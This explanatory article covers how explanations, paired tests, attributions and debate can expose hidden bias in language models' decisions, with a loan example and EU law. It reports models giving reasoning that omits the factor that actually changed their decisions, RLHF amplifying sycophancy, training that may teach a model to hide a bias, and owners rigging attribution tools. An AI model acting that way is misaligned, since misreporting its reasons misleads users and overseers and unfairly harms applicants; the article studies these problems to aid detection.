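# Using explanations and debate to reveal biased AI reasoning to human judges

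## What biased AI reasoning is and why people ask for explanations or debate

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to write replies to users' text. People ask language models factual questions, and organisations can use them to help decide which job applicants to interview or which borrowers to lend to. Sometimes a model's answer depends on something that should not affect it, such as a borrower's religion or a user's remark about which answer they expect. People can rarely detect this from the answer alone, because a loan refusal based on religion can read exactly like one based on debt.

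Researchers have proposed two ways to reveal such an influence. The system can explain its answer, or two systems can argue before a judge, who decides which of them is right. The judge is a person or an AI model standing in for one. Both methods rely on the judge as much as on the system, and judges have biases of their own.

### Two senses of "bias"

In everyday English, "biased" has a normative sense, so calling a decision biased criticises it. *Algorithmic Bias* (Birhane, 2026) uses the term in roughly this sense, for discriminatory, unjust or inaccurate results that correlate with race, gender or other attributes of a person or group.

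Bias also has an older, more neutral sense. Danks and London (2017), in *Algorithmic Bias in Autonomous Systems*, count any departure from a standard as a bias, and note that the same thing can depart from one standard while meeting another. In the American figures they cite, women made up 7.8 per cent of aerospace engineers and 97 per cent of speech and language pathologists. Both numbers are far from women's share of the population. Judging whether either reflects an injustice requires knowing how it came about and applying a separate moral standard.

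*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) applies the neutral sense to language models. It defines a bias as a systematic shift in a model's decisions caused by the presence or absence of some feature in the input, whether or not the shift is unfair. This definition suits anyone who wants to find biases, because an experiment can establish that a shift exists but not that it is wrong. For example, a hiring model's preference for Spanish speakers may be appropriate if the customers speak Spanish, but it looks much harder to defend if the work never requires the language.

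A bias can also be bad without being unfair to anyone. Waters and Honenberger (2025), in *AI biases as asymmetries*, argue that many AI biases are harmless, and they list erroneous representation and unfair treatment as separate ways a bias can do damage. The descriptive definition covers both. In social bias, the more familiar kind, a feature such as religion or gender changes a decision about a person. A less familiar kind is bias towards wrong answers. For example, a model might answer a neutral question correctly but endorse a mistaken belief when the user mentions it. That feature of the input shifts the output and gives the user a false answer, without discriminating against anyone.

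### A pair of loan applications

In this invented example, a bank uses a language model to approve or refuse loans. An applicant earns $64,000 a year, spends 38 per cent of it on existing debts, has not missed a payment in six years and wants to borrow $20,000. Application A contains these facts and a few lines about the applicant's job. Application B is identical except for one added sentence, which says that the applicant attends a Hindu temple every week.

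The model approves A, with the explanation that six years of on-time payments outweigh a fairly heavy debt load. It rejects B, with the explanation that debts at 38 per cent of income leave too little margin despite the on-time payments.

Suppose a loan officer reviews B alone and finds that the 38 per cent figure is correct. Debt load is a proper ground for refusal, and a cautious lender might well refuse at that level. Every statement in the explanation is true, and none mentions religion. An officer who reviewed only A would be just as satisfied. The evidence of bias lies in the difference between the two decisions, but an applicant normally sends in only one application, so the officer has no second decision to compare.

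The bank's past decisions would be of limited help. Real applicants who attend a temple differ from other applicants in income, debts and much else, and these differences could explain a gap in approval rates without any bias in the model. A paired test isolates the effect of the sentence. The tester gives the model two inputs that differ in one feature and compares its decisions. A single pair proves little, since a model's output can vary by chance even on identical files. Suppose the bank runs 1,000 pairs, and adding the sentence turns 60 approvals into refusals and 20 refusals into approvals. The approval rate has dropped by four percentage points, and a split of 60 to 20 is very unlikely to arise by chance.

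Arcuschin and colleagues found real shifts of about this size in models' loan and hiring decisions, although in their loan example the shift favoured applicants from minority religions. The models' stated reasons mostly did not mention the factor behind the shift. The researchers call such a factor an unverbalized bias.

### How human ratings train a model, and what raters miss

One might hope that developers would train such habits out of a model before a bank ever used it. They do train models on human judgments, usually by a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters compare two replies to the same prompt and choose the better one. From many such choices the developers fit a second model, the reward model, which assigns a score $r$ to any reply. The commonest way of fitting it assumes that the chance of a rater preferring reply $y$ to reply $y'$ depends only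 on the gap between their scores:

$$P(y \text{ preferred to } y') = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y)-r(y'))}}$$

Equal scores mean that raters split evenly, and a wider gap means a more lopsided split. The developers then adjust the language model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty if it differs too much from the original model.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a bias in the raters affects a model trained by this procedure. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to affirm what the user believes even when it is false. In the ideal case, training multiplies the original probability of each reply by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the reply's score and $\beta$ is how strongly training favours high scores, and then rescales the results to add up to one.

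In an invented example, a user holds a mistaken belief, and the model has only two possible replies, one that agrees and one that corrects. Before this training, it gives each half the time. Raters prefer the agreeing reply in 60 per cent of comparisons, so the odds are 1.5 to 1 and the score gap is $\ln 1.5$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model agrees 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 5$, the odds become $1.5^5$, about 7.6 to 1, and the model agrees 88 per cent of the time, far more often than raters preferred agreement. If raters reliably preferred correction, the same arithmetic would make the model correct the user more often.

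OpenAI has described a possible case of this in a product. An April 2025 update to ChatGPT added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks as a reward signal. The company's early assessment was that this change and several others, which had each looked beneficial, may together have made the model more sycophantic.

Raters also make mistakes for reasons unrelated to a preference for agreement. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, list missing knowledge and limited capacity alongside bias. For instance, a rater may need to know both medicine and law to judge whether an injury amounts to malpractice. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from Britain's AI Security Institute, gives the example of a rater who may be unable to tell from reading computer code whether it will run. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) observed in *AI safety via debate* that the flaw in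 an answer may be too subtle for a person to detect. In all these cases the rater can reward only what looks right, so a wrong answer that looks right earns the same score as a correct one.

The refusal of application B would score well under such a system because a rater would find a clear explanation, an accurate figure and a sensible reason. That rating would not discourage the model from using religion, and neither would hiring more raters to review files one at a time.

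Scalable oversight refers to methods that help a judge supervise a system that knows or can do more than the judge. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) say these methods are needed because human feedback must stay accurate, even on tasks where models outdo human experts, if developers are to keep training models on it.

### Asking for reasons, or for an argument

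The simpler proposal is to have the system give its reasons. Many models already write out step-by-step reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and a user can also ask for a justification afterwards. If the model had written that temple attendance made the applicant a worse risk, the loan officer could have overruled it. Checking a line of reasoning is often easier than producing one, so judges may be able to supervise work they could not have done themselves. This assumes that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that produced the decision. The explanations for A and B leave out the one factor that differed between them.

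Debate adds a second system that argues for the opposing answer or attacks the first system's answer, and the judge picks a winner. A system rewarded for winning has an incentive to bring up whatever its rival left out. If the first system defended the refusal of B, its opponent could point out that A was approved with the same debts. To do so, it would need both files, or a way to run the model again with the sentence removed. Otherwise, the two systems could only argue over whether 38 per cent is too much, and either could win without religion coming up.

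Experimenters usually test whether debate helps by comparing it with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge may question it. The experimenter assigns the answer, which is wrong about half the time. Kenton and colleagues use this to simulate a worst case of RLHF, in which human feedback does not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. In open consultancy, the system chooses which answer to argue for. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) compares the judge in consultancy to anyone deciding whether to accept one model's answer. Open consultancy is closer to daily use, since a deployed model normally picks its own answer.

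What counts as success in an experiment depends heavily on the baseline. A judge who believes everything will be right 50 per cent of the time under consultancy, but 75 per cent of the time under open consultancy with a system that is right 75 per cent of the time. If judges were right 70 per cent of the time after a debate, the debate would beat the first baseline but fall short of the second.

### What has to go right

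Whichever method the bank chose, three things would have to go right for that method to reliably expose the bias against application B.

A judge can find the bias only if it appears in what the judge sees. Even a careful loan officer can't find religious bias in an explanation that discusses only debt, or in a debate in which neither side mentions religion.

The judge also has to notice it. Suppose the explanation for B had included a vague remark that the applicant's "community commitments" might bring unplanned expenses. Some officers would question that phrase and others would read past it, depending largely on their prior belief, which is what a judge believes about the question before seeing any explanation or debate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) describes two tendencies that can get in the way. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek and favour evidence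 for what one already believes. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer and neglect evidence against it. An officer who starts out thinking the model is sound is prone to both, and even highly trained judges may start with that belief. The paper notes that a judge may assume the system must be very competent, because otherwise nobody would be paying to have it evaluated. Confirmation bias can also work against the model. An officer convinced that the bank's software is prejudiced may see prejudice in a refusal that was actually based on debt.

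Finally, training must not teach the system to hide the bias. Imagine that the model relies on religion in some of its refusals and admits this in 40 per cent of the explanations for them. If raters catch half of the admissions, they catch one case in five and mark it down. The model can avoid the low marks by no longer using religion or by no longer mentioning it, and a rater who sees one file at a time can't tell which has happened. If the model only stops mentioning religion, the developer will see higher ratings and fewer caught cases, just as if the bias had gone, while the biased refusals continue.

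## Ways to make an AI system justify its output

Four kinds of justification are common. Feature attributions and counterfactual explanations come from rerunning the system on altered inputs and recording how its output changes. The other two are texts that a language model writes, either an explanation after its decision or reasoning before it. The texts are easier to read, but rerunning the system can expose a factor that the model would never include in them. The judge still has to work out what that factor means.

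### Feature attributions

A feature attribution gives each feature of the input a number showing how much it raised or lowered the output. To compute one, a tester needs the input, a numerical output such as the probability of approval, and a way to run the system with some features left out. The judge receives these numbers, and a bias would show as a sizeable number beside a feature that should not affect the output.

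The best-known method uses a formula that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's winnings among its members. Let $N$ be the set of all $n$ features, and let $v(S)$ be the system's output when it has only the features in the set $S$. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

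The term in square brackets is the change in output from adding feature $i$ to the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in $S$ come before $i$. The Shapley value is therefore the average change in output from adding feature $i$, taken over all orderings.

Suppose a credit model uses only income and postcode. For one applicant it gives a score of 0.50 with neither feature, 0.70 with income alone, 0.40 with postcode alone and 0.55 with both. Two features can arrive in two orders:

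| Order | Change from income | Change from postcode |
|---|---|---|
| Income first | 0.70 − 0.50 = +0.20 | 0.55 − 0.70 = −0.15 |
| Postcode first | 0.55 − 0.40 = +0.15 | 0.40 − 0.50 = −0.10 |
| Average | +0.175 | −0.125 |

The two averages add up to +0.05, the gap between 0.50 and 0.55. Shapley values always add up to the whole change in the score. A judge who saw only the final score of 0.55 would not learn that the postcode had cancelled most of the benefit of a good income.

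Shapley values depend on how the software leaves out a feature. Most models can't run with a blank where the postcode should be, so the software usually fills the gap with other applicants' postcodes and averages the results. Using a different comparison group of applicants can change the Shapley values for the same decision. The calculation also grows quickly with the number of features. Twenty features have 1,048,576 possible subsets, so the software often estimates the values from a sample.

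A tester could apply the same method to application B, the loan file with the temple sentence. Each sentence would be a feature, and $v$ would be the model's probability of approving. If the temple sentence lowers that probability, the sentence would normally get a negative value, even though the model's written explanation covers only debt.

### Features that stand in for others

The −0.125 for postcode is harder to interpret. A postcode carries information about house prices and local employment, and a lender might defend using that information. But the postcode may also carry information about ethnicity and so act as a proxy, a feature that stands in for another.

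Suppose 70 per cent of the people in this applicant's postcode belong to an ethnic minority, compared with 10 per cent across the area the bank serves. A model that marks down the postcode then mostly marks down minority applicants. The model has no field for ethnicity, so the attribution contains no number for it. The judge has to recognise the postcode as a proxy, and someone who knows the city is far more likely to do so than a reviewer in another country. Free text makes this harder, because a surname, a school or a sports club can also be a proxy.

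Recognising a possible proxy doesn't show why the model uses it. An analyst could check whether the postcode still predicts missed payments among applicants of the same ethnicity with similar finances. If it doesn't, the lender's business reason for using it looks weak. This check requires data on real applicants' ethnicity, which lenders often don't have.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the decision. The tester takes a refused application and searches for a small change that makes the system approve it. The judge receives a sentence such as "approved if income were higher", usually with a figure. The explanation would reveal a bias if the change involved a feature that should not matter.

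Most refusals have several counterfactuals. In file B, existing debts take $24,320 of a $64,000 income, or 38 per cent. Suppose the model would approve the file if that share were 35 per cent or less. The bank could then truthfully write that it would have approved the loan at an income of about $69,500, or that it would have approved the loan without the sentence about the temple. Anyone able to rerun the model could confirm both statements, but only the second reveals the bias.

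The search's designer decides which of these the applicant sees. Designers often restrict the search to things an applicant can reasonably change, such as income but not age, so that the advice is useful. That restriction would also exclude religion, but a tester looking for bias has to alter the features that should make no difference, as in a paired test.

A language model can also write a counterfactual when asked, but this is only a prediction of its own behaviour unless someone edits the file and runs the model on it again.

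### Reasons written after the decision

The easiest justification to obtain is an explanation that the model writes after making its decision. The model receives the application, its decision and a request for reasons, and writes a paragraph of ordinary prose for the judge. It could have written the explanations for both loan files this way. The judge could detect a bias if an explanation named the improper factor or gave a reason that the file contradicted.

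The model writes this text after the decision is fixed. It produces words that plausibly follow from the file and the decision, which it can do without recovering what caused the decision. Given a refusal decided by a coin toss, it could still write a sensible paragraph about debt. A fluent explanation is therefore weak evidence of how the decision was made.

### A chain of thought written before the decision

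A chain of thought comes before the answer, so it can affect the answer. A language model writes one word or part of a word at a time, and what it has already written becomes part of the input for what follows. If the model writes that debts at 38 per cent are too high, that sentence can push it towards refusal. The judge receives the reasoning, which may run to thousands of words, although some companies show users only a summary.

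A bias could show directly, in a step that mentions religion, or less directly, if the model applied a stricter standard to one file than to another with the same figures. In the loan example, the model might call the same debt load "manageable" in A and "worrying" in B.

However, the application stays in the model's input throughout its reasoning, so the temple sentence can still influence the answer directly. It can also influence the choice of the word "worrying". Either influence would be an unverbalized bias if the temple sentence didn't appear in any reasoning step.

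### The legal right to an explanation

European Union law gives people some rights to an explanation, mainly through the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data. Its Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. This right does not apply to decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with explicit consent. An organisation that relies on a contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 22 also bars such decisions from relying on specially protected data, such as religion or ethnicity, except under narrow conditions.

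The word "explanation" appears in the regulation's preamble, not in Article 22. The preamble is not binding in the way the articles are, and lawyers argued for years over whether a right to an explanation existed. Article 15 is more specific and gives people who ask a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them.

The Court of Justice of the EU settled much of this argument in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case about a phone contract costing €10 a month. A mobile operator refused an Austrian customer because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. When she asked how the agency had reached that rating, it told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting" and sent her a score that indicated very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear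 signs that this information did not match the assessment behind the refusal.

The Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must let them understand which of their personal data went into the decision. Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every computational step would meet this standard, because most people could not follow them. The company must provide the explanation even if the system is complex.

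Under the ruling, the Vienna court could find it sufficient to give the customer a counterfactual, which states how far different personal data would have changed the result. For the bank in the loan example, a sentence about income might therefore meet much of the duty. But the applicant must still be able to understand which personal data the bank used, so an explanation that discussed only income would be insufficient if the model used the temple sentence.

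### Whether the law requires a faithful explanation

The words "actually applied" come close to a legal requirement of faithfulness. A plausible account of some other procedure would not satisfy them, and the Court of Justice of the EU told Dun & Bradstreet to explain how it had reached the real result. The duty falls on the company, but a company that uses a language model may not know what drove a decision. If the company passes on the model's explanation without testing it, the company may break this rule without realising.

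Applicants have only limited means of checking whether an explanation is accurate. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed giving the customer the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, which would have let her check the explanation against other cases. The Vienna court asked whether she had to receive enough information to verify its accuracy, and the Court of Justice did not grant her a general right to that much. If a company objects that the material contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austria could not keep a rule that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake.

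Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that organisations base on the output of a high-risk AI system. The Act classes most systems that assess creditworthiness or screen job applicants as high-risk. A person may ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the decision's main elements if the decision significantly affects them in a way that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can apply even if an employee made the final decision, but not where other EU law already grants it. The article does not expressly require the explanation to be faithful. Its wording could be read to require this, since an explanation that left out the real cause would arguably omit a main element of the decision.

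Article 14 protects people less directly, by requiring developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can interpret the output correctly, override it and stay aware of automation bias. The article does not entitle the applicant to an explanation or set a test for whether the reasons shown to an overseer are the real ones.

### What applies in December 2026

Articles 15 and 22 of the GDPR apply now, and they can cover more than the phrase "solely automated" suggests. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a briefing on the legal site Mondaq, describes a 2023 judgment on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court of Justice held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, so a bank can't necessarily avoid the rules by having an officer sign off on the result.

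A separate European Commission proposal would amend the GDPR. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) later reported that the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to have removed that change from a draft. The Council agreed its position in October 2026, but White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the Council still had to negotiate with the European Parliament.

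In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026) postponed most of the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 of the Act now applies to credit and hiring systems from 2 December 2027.

It is less clear when Article 86 starts to apply. The amendment did not change its wording, and the article falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify credit and hiring systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, though those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. If a bank refuses an applicant in December 2026, the applicant can therefore rely on the GDPR but would have a doubtful case under Article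 86.

The same amendment also helps with proxies. Its new Article 4a lets developers and users of AI systems process specially protected data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect or correct certain harmful biases. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough, and they must delete the protected data afterwards. The Future of Privacy Forum notes in *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* that the article extends this permission beyond high-risk systems but lets organisations choose whether to look for bias. A bank could use Article 4a to investigate the postcode. A paired test on invented applications, like the one with the temple sentence, would not need real people's data.

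### Why imperfect reasons can still be useful

An explanation that may be unfaithful can still give an applicant something to dispute, which a bare refusal does not. If a bank says it refused a loan because debts take up 38 per cent of income, the applicant can check the figure and dispute it if it is wrong. In the Austrian case, the customer received an explanation that did not fit the outcome, and the mismatch became part of her case.

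An auditor can also check whether the bank applies a stated reason consistently across cases. If debts at 38 per cent of income justify refusing B, they should count equally against other applicants with similar records. Suppose an auditor collects 400 applications with debts between 36 and 40 per cent of income and no missed payments, half of which mention a religion. If the bank approved 70 per cent of the applications that mention a religion and 85 per cent of the rest, debt alone can't account for the gap. The bank would have to point to some other difference between the groups, which the auditor could then check. This audit works even if the stated reason isn't faithful, and it can provide evidence that the reason is incomplete.

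This works only if the reasons are specific. "Your overall profile did not meet our criteria" fits any refusal. The explanations for A and B are better, but they still allow evasion, because in one a good payment record outweighs the debt and in the other the debt outweighs the record. A bank that had to state the debt level at which it refuses applicants with good payment records would find it harder to defend both decisions.

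A plausible but wrong explanation may also persuade a judge to accept a bad decision and lead the applicant to fix the wrong problem. B's applicant might spend two years paying down debts when the temple sentence made the difference. A regulator who requires reasons therefore also needs the power to obtain other applicants' files, or to rerun the system on altered ones.

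## Whether the stated reasons name the real cause of a decision

To find out whether a model's reasons are faithful, researchers can run a paired test, changing one feature of the input, and check whether the reasoning cites that feature. Since 2023, such experiments have repeatedly found that models leave out something that changed their answers. Written reasoning is more faithful when a model can't reach its answer without it, but a model rarely needs written reasoning to apply a small bias in an ordinary loan or hiring decision.

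### What a paired test measures

In a paired test, the model usually makes the same decision on both files, so the evidence of bias comes from the pairs where the decision flips. Some flips are noise, but noise should flip about as many decisions in one direction as in the other, whereas a bias makes one direction more common.

McNemar's test, published in 1947, measures this imbalance. If $b$ pairs flip in favour of one version and $c$ pairs flip in favour of the other, the test statistic is

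$$\chi^2=\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c}$$

If the feature had no effect, the statistic would exceed 3.84 in less than 5 per cent of tests. In the invented bank test, where the flips split 60 to 20, it is $39^2/80$, or about 19. Chance alone would produce a value at least that large in roughly one in 75,000 tests.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models by having them screen invented applicants for real American job postings. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, which were distinctively Black or distinctively white. GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, treated both applicants alike in about 94 per cent of 24,024 pairs. In the rest, it chose only the white-named applicant 953 times and only the Black-named applicant 443 times, a gap of 2.12 percentage points. The 13 newer models either showed no clear gap or favoured the Black-named applicants, by up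 to 3.01 points. Every model answered with a single word, so the study measured their bias but not whether they would have mentioned it.

A paired test isolates the effect of one attribute only if the two versions differ in nothing else. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) gave five models male and female versions of 2,484 résumés with identical work histories. All five estimated salaries about 1 to 3 per cent higher, on average, for the male versions. But the versions also differed in descriptive words, such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. The researchers varied these words separately from the name, title and pronouns. Where the name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect, they accounted for a third to three fifths of the gap, and the descriptive words accounted for the rest. A tester who changed everything at once and attributed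 the whole gap to the name would have overstated the name's effect.

### Searching for biases that nobody suspects

An ordinary paired test detects only the biases that the tester thought of, because the tester has to choose which feature to change. Arcuschin and colleagues automated that choice.

Their program sorted the applications for a task into ten groups by similarity and showed three from each group to a language model, which proposed features that might affect a decision. This model saw only those 30 applications and none of the decisions, so it could not fit its proposals to the results. It also wrote instructions for adding each feature to an application and for removing it. A second model followed those instructions to produce pairs of applications with and without the feature, and a third checked each pair for accidental differences. That check ruled out 42 per cent of the proposed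 features.

A feature that survives counts as an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. McNemar's test must find a significant imbalance among the flipped pairs, and the model must rarely cite the feature as a reason in those pairs. Let $D$ be the set of flipped pairs, and let $V(x)$ be 1 if the reasoning for either version of pair $x$ cites the feature and 0 if it does not. The second condition is then

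$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}V(x)\le 0.30$$

If the reasoning lists temple attendance among the applicant's details but never uses it, $V$ is 0, because repeating a fact from the file does not count as citing it. If the reasoning states that religion is "not a factor", $V$ is 1, even though religion may have swayed the decision. This definition is lenient toward the model, so the search will miss some biases that the model's reasoning denies.

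The 30 per cent threshold is a judgment call that allows for mistakes by the language model reading the reasoning. That model agreed with human annotators on 84 per cent of a sample of 100. A somewhat different threshold would have changed little, because most features were cited either very often or very rarely.

Testing many features also creates false alarms. If 50 features had no effect and the program tested each at the 5 per cent level, two or three would look significant by luck. The Bonferroni correction reduces this risk by dividing the 5 per cent among the features, so each of the 50 has to reach 0.1 per cent. The program also worked in stages, starting with about 200 applications and doubling the number each time. Along the way, it dropped features that had little chance of reaching significance and stopped testing early those with very strong evidence.

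### What the search found

The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan approval and university admission. In the loan task, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than applicants from majority religions with the same finances. It cited religion in 12.4 per cent of the responses where the decision flipped. The paper reports 2,500 inputs for this result, the whole loan dataset, but its results table marks the test as stopped early, so the true number of pairs was probably smaller.

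Another of the study's loan files shows how reasoning can hide a bias without containing a false statement. The applicant was a 55-year-old janitor who reported an income of $156,564. When the file described him as Caucasian, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that this was far too high for a janitor, suggested possible fraud and refused the loan. When the file described him as African American, it called the same figure a strong income and approved the loan. Across 1,490 pairs, belonging to an ethnic minority raised the approval rate by 6.0 percentage points, and the reasoning cited ethnicity in 1.7 per cent of the pairs in which the decision changed.

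In hiring, the gender and race biases that models left out of their stated reasons all favoured women or applicants whose names or other details are associated with Black Americans. The ranges below cover several ways of signalling the same attribute, such as changing a pronoun or a first name.

| Model | Advantage for women (points) | Advantage for Black applicants (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | – | 3.3 |
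| Gemma 3 27B | 5.0 | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.9 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.8–3.0 | 2.8–3.4 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | – | 2.7–3.1 |
| QwQ-32B | 3.1–3.7 | 3.5–5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–5.1 | 3.0–3.7 |

QwQ-32B also favoured Spanish speakers by 4.0 points for a job that did not ask for Spanish. A dash in the table means that the search reported no unverbalized bias, but the model may still be biased. Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' backgrounds much more openly than the other models. It mentioned one race-related feature in 67.5 per cent of its ordinary responses, compared with 6 per cent for GPT-4.1. The search excluded many of Grok's possible biases because its responses already mentioned the factors involved.

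Arcuschin and colleagues tested whether the search could find biases by instructing a model to favour or disfavour a feature and either hide this in its reasoning or state it openly. The search found 85 per cent of the hidden biases and correctly flagged none of the openly stated ones.

The sizes of the natural biases are less certain than their existence. The 95 per cent interval for the religion result runs from 0.4 to 7.0 points, and a third of the 52 reported biases have intervals that include zero. The intervals are wide partly because the researchers used a formula for two unrelated groups, when one that accounted for the pairing would usually give narrower intervals. The hiring task used only one job, in software engineering, so the preference for women might not hold for nurses or warehouse staff.

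### Why one case cannot reveal a bias of this size

An auditor can use the religion result to estimate roughly how many files they need. Suppose changing the applicant's religion flips 10 per cent of decisions, with a net effect of 3.7 points. Out of 1,000 pairs, the decision would stay the same in about 900, flip in favour of the minority religion in 68 or 69, and flip against it in 31 or 32.

For a single applicant, rerunning the file with a different religion would leave the decision unchanged nine times in ten. A flip in the direction of the bias would be very weak evidence that the model is biased, because such flips happen in 6.85 per cent of pairs with this bias and would happen in 5 per cent if the flips were pure noise. The flip could still matter a great deal to the applicant. If the software always gives the same output for the same file, the rerun proves that religion changed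 this decision, but it does not show whether the model is biased or merely erratic. An officer who reads one explanation and cannot rerun the file has less evidence than the auditor.

The number of pairs an auditor needs follows from a standard formula. If $p$ is the share of pairs that flip and $d$ is the net effect, then

$$n=\frac{\left(z_{\alpha/2}\sqrt{p}+z_{\beta}\sqrt{p-d^2}\right)^2}{d^2}$$

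The two $z$ values depend on how strict the test is and how often it should detect a real effect. They are 1.96 and 0.84 for a two-sided test at the 5 per cent level with 80 per cent power. With $p=0.10$ and $d=0.037$, the auditor needs about 570 pairs.

This assumes that the pairs are independent, that the edit changes only religion, and that the auditor picked religion in advance. It also assumes the 10 per cent flip rate, which was not reported for this result. Arcuschin and colleagues saw rates between 5 and 20 per cent across their tests, and the number of pairs needed rises from about 285 at 5 per cent to about 1,140 at 20 per cent. An auditor who tested 50 features and corrected for the multiple tests would need about 1,240 pairs at the 10 per cent rate, which software can produce in an afternoon.

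### Misleading reasons and misleading attributions

The method of planting an influence in a prompt and checking whether the model's reasoning mentions it goes back to *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin et al., 2023). In one version, Turpin and colleagues reordered the options in the prompt's solved multiple-choice examples so that the correct answer was always (A). The models then tended to choose (A) on the new question too, and wrote step-by-step arguments for it even when it was wrong. According to the summary in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026), biased prompts lowered accuracy by as much as 36 per cent on a suite of tasks.

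A system's owner can rig even feature attributions, which come from rerunning the system rather than from its own account. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack and colleagues (2020) did this to two popular attribution tools, which feed a system large numbers of altered inputs, many of them unlike any real application. They trained a detector to recognise these artificial inputs and placed it in front of a discriminatory classifier. The combined system based its decisions on race for real people and on a harmless feature for the artificial inputs, so the tools could report the harmless feature as the one that mattered.

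Aïvodji and colleagues (2019) described a related trick in *Fairwashing*. Their software searches for a short list of simple rules that agrees with most of a discriminatory system's decisions but scores well on a measure of fairness. A company could publish the rules as its explanation, and anyone who checked them against its decisions would find that they usually matched.

Both tricks require a dishonest owner, whereas Turpin's models produced misleading reasons without anyone asking them to. A paired test is harder to cheat than the attribution tools because both files in a pair can look like ordinary applications. It still works only if the owner gives the auditor the same system that decides real cases.

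### Results from newer models

Companies have since trained models to reason at length before answering, but these models still often leave out what changed their answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25 per cent of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. On the loan task, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same number of unverbalized biases in QwQ-32B, a model trained to reason, as in an ordinary model of the same size and family.

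*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) reports larger effects in hiring. Instructions not to discriminate almost eliminated bias in a simple screening task. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a description of the company or an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent in favour of Black and female applicants. Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision on 63 résumés when only the applicant's apparent race or gender changed, and its reasoning never mentioned race or gender as a factor in those cases. With no mentions in 63 cases, the true rate of mentions is unlikely to be much above 5 per cent.

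In part of that study, asking for reasoning didn't reveal the bias but did affect its measured size. With the company description alone, three leading models showed a racial gap of 6 to 9 per cent when they answered yes or no, and no measurable gap when they reasoned first. The gap returned once the hiring became selective. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), which tested 18 models on AI-written résumés and looked at ethnic groups in Singapore, found that asking for a rationale did not reliably reduce bias and may have increased it in some models. An employer therefore can't assume that requiring a model to give reasons will make its decisions fairer.

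People can catch crude cases of bias by reading a model's reasoning. In *Investigating Thinking Behaviours of Reasoning-Based Language Models for Social Bias Mitigation*, Luo, Maab and colleagues (2025) had people read 300 selected reasoning traces, mainly from a small model's wrong answers to questions designed to elicit stereotypes. In 85 per cent of the traces, the reasoning repeated a stereotype and used it to justify the conclusion. The sample is a poor guide to how often this happens, because the researchers chose traces that had visibly gone wrong.

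Rajwal, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Do Biased Models Have Biased Thoughts?*, scored the bias in five models' answers and in their reasoning, across 11 kinds of social bias. In most cases, the correlation between the two scores was below 0.6. Even at 0.6, one score would account for only about 36 per cent of the variation in the other. Labelling errors may partly explain the weak correlation, since a language model supplied the reference labels for biased reasoning and such errors usually lower a correlation. The researchers also found that inserting unbiased reasoning into the prompt made all five models' answers less biased, so the reasoning does affect the answer, even though it predicts poorly whether the answer is biased.

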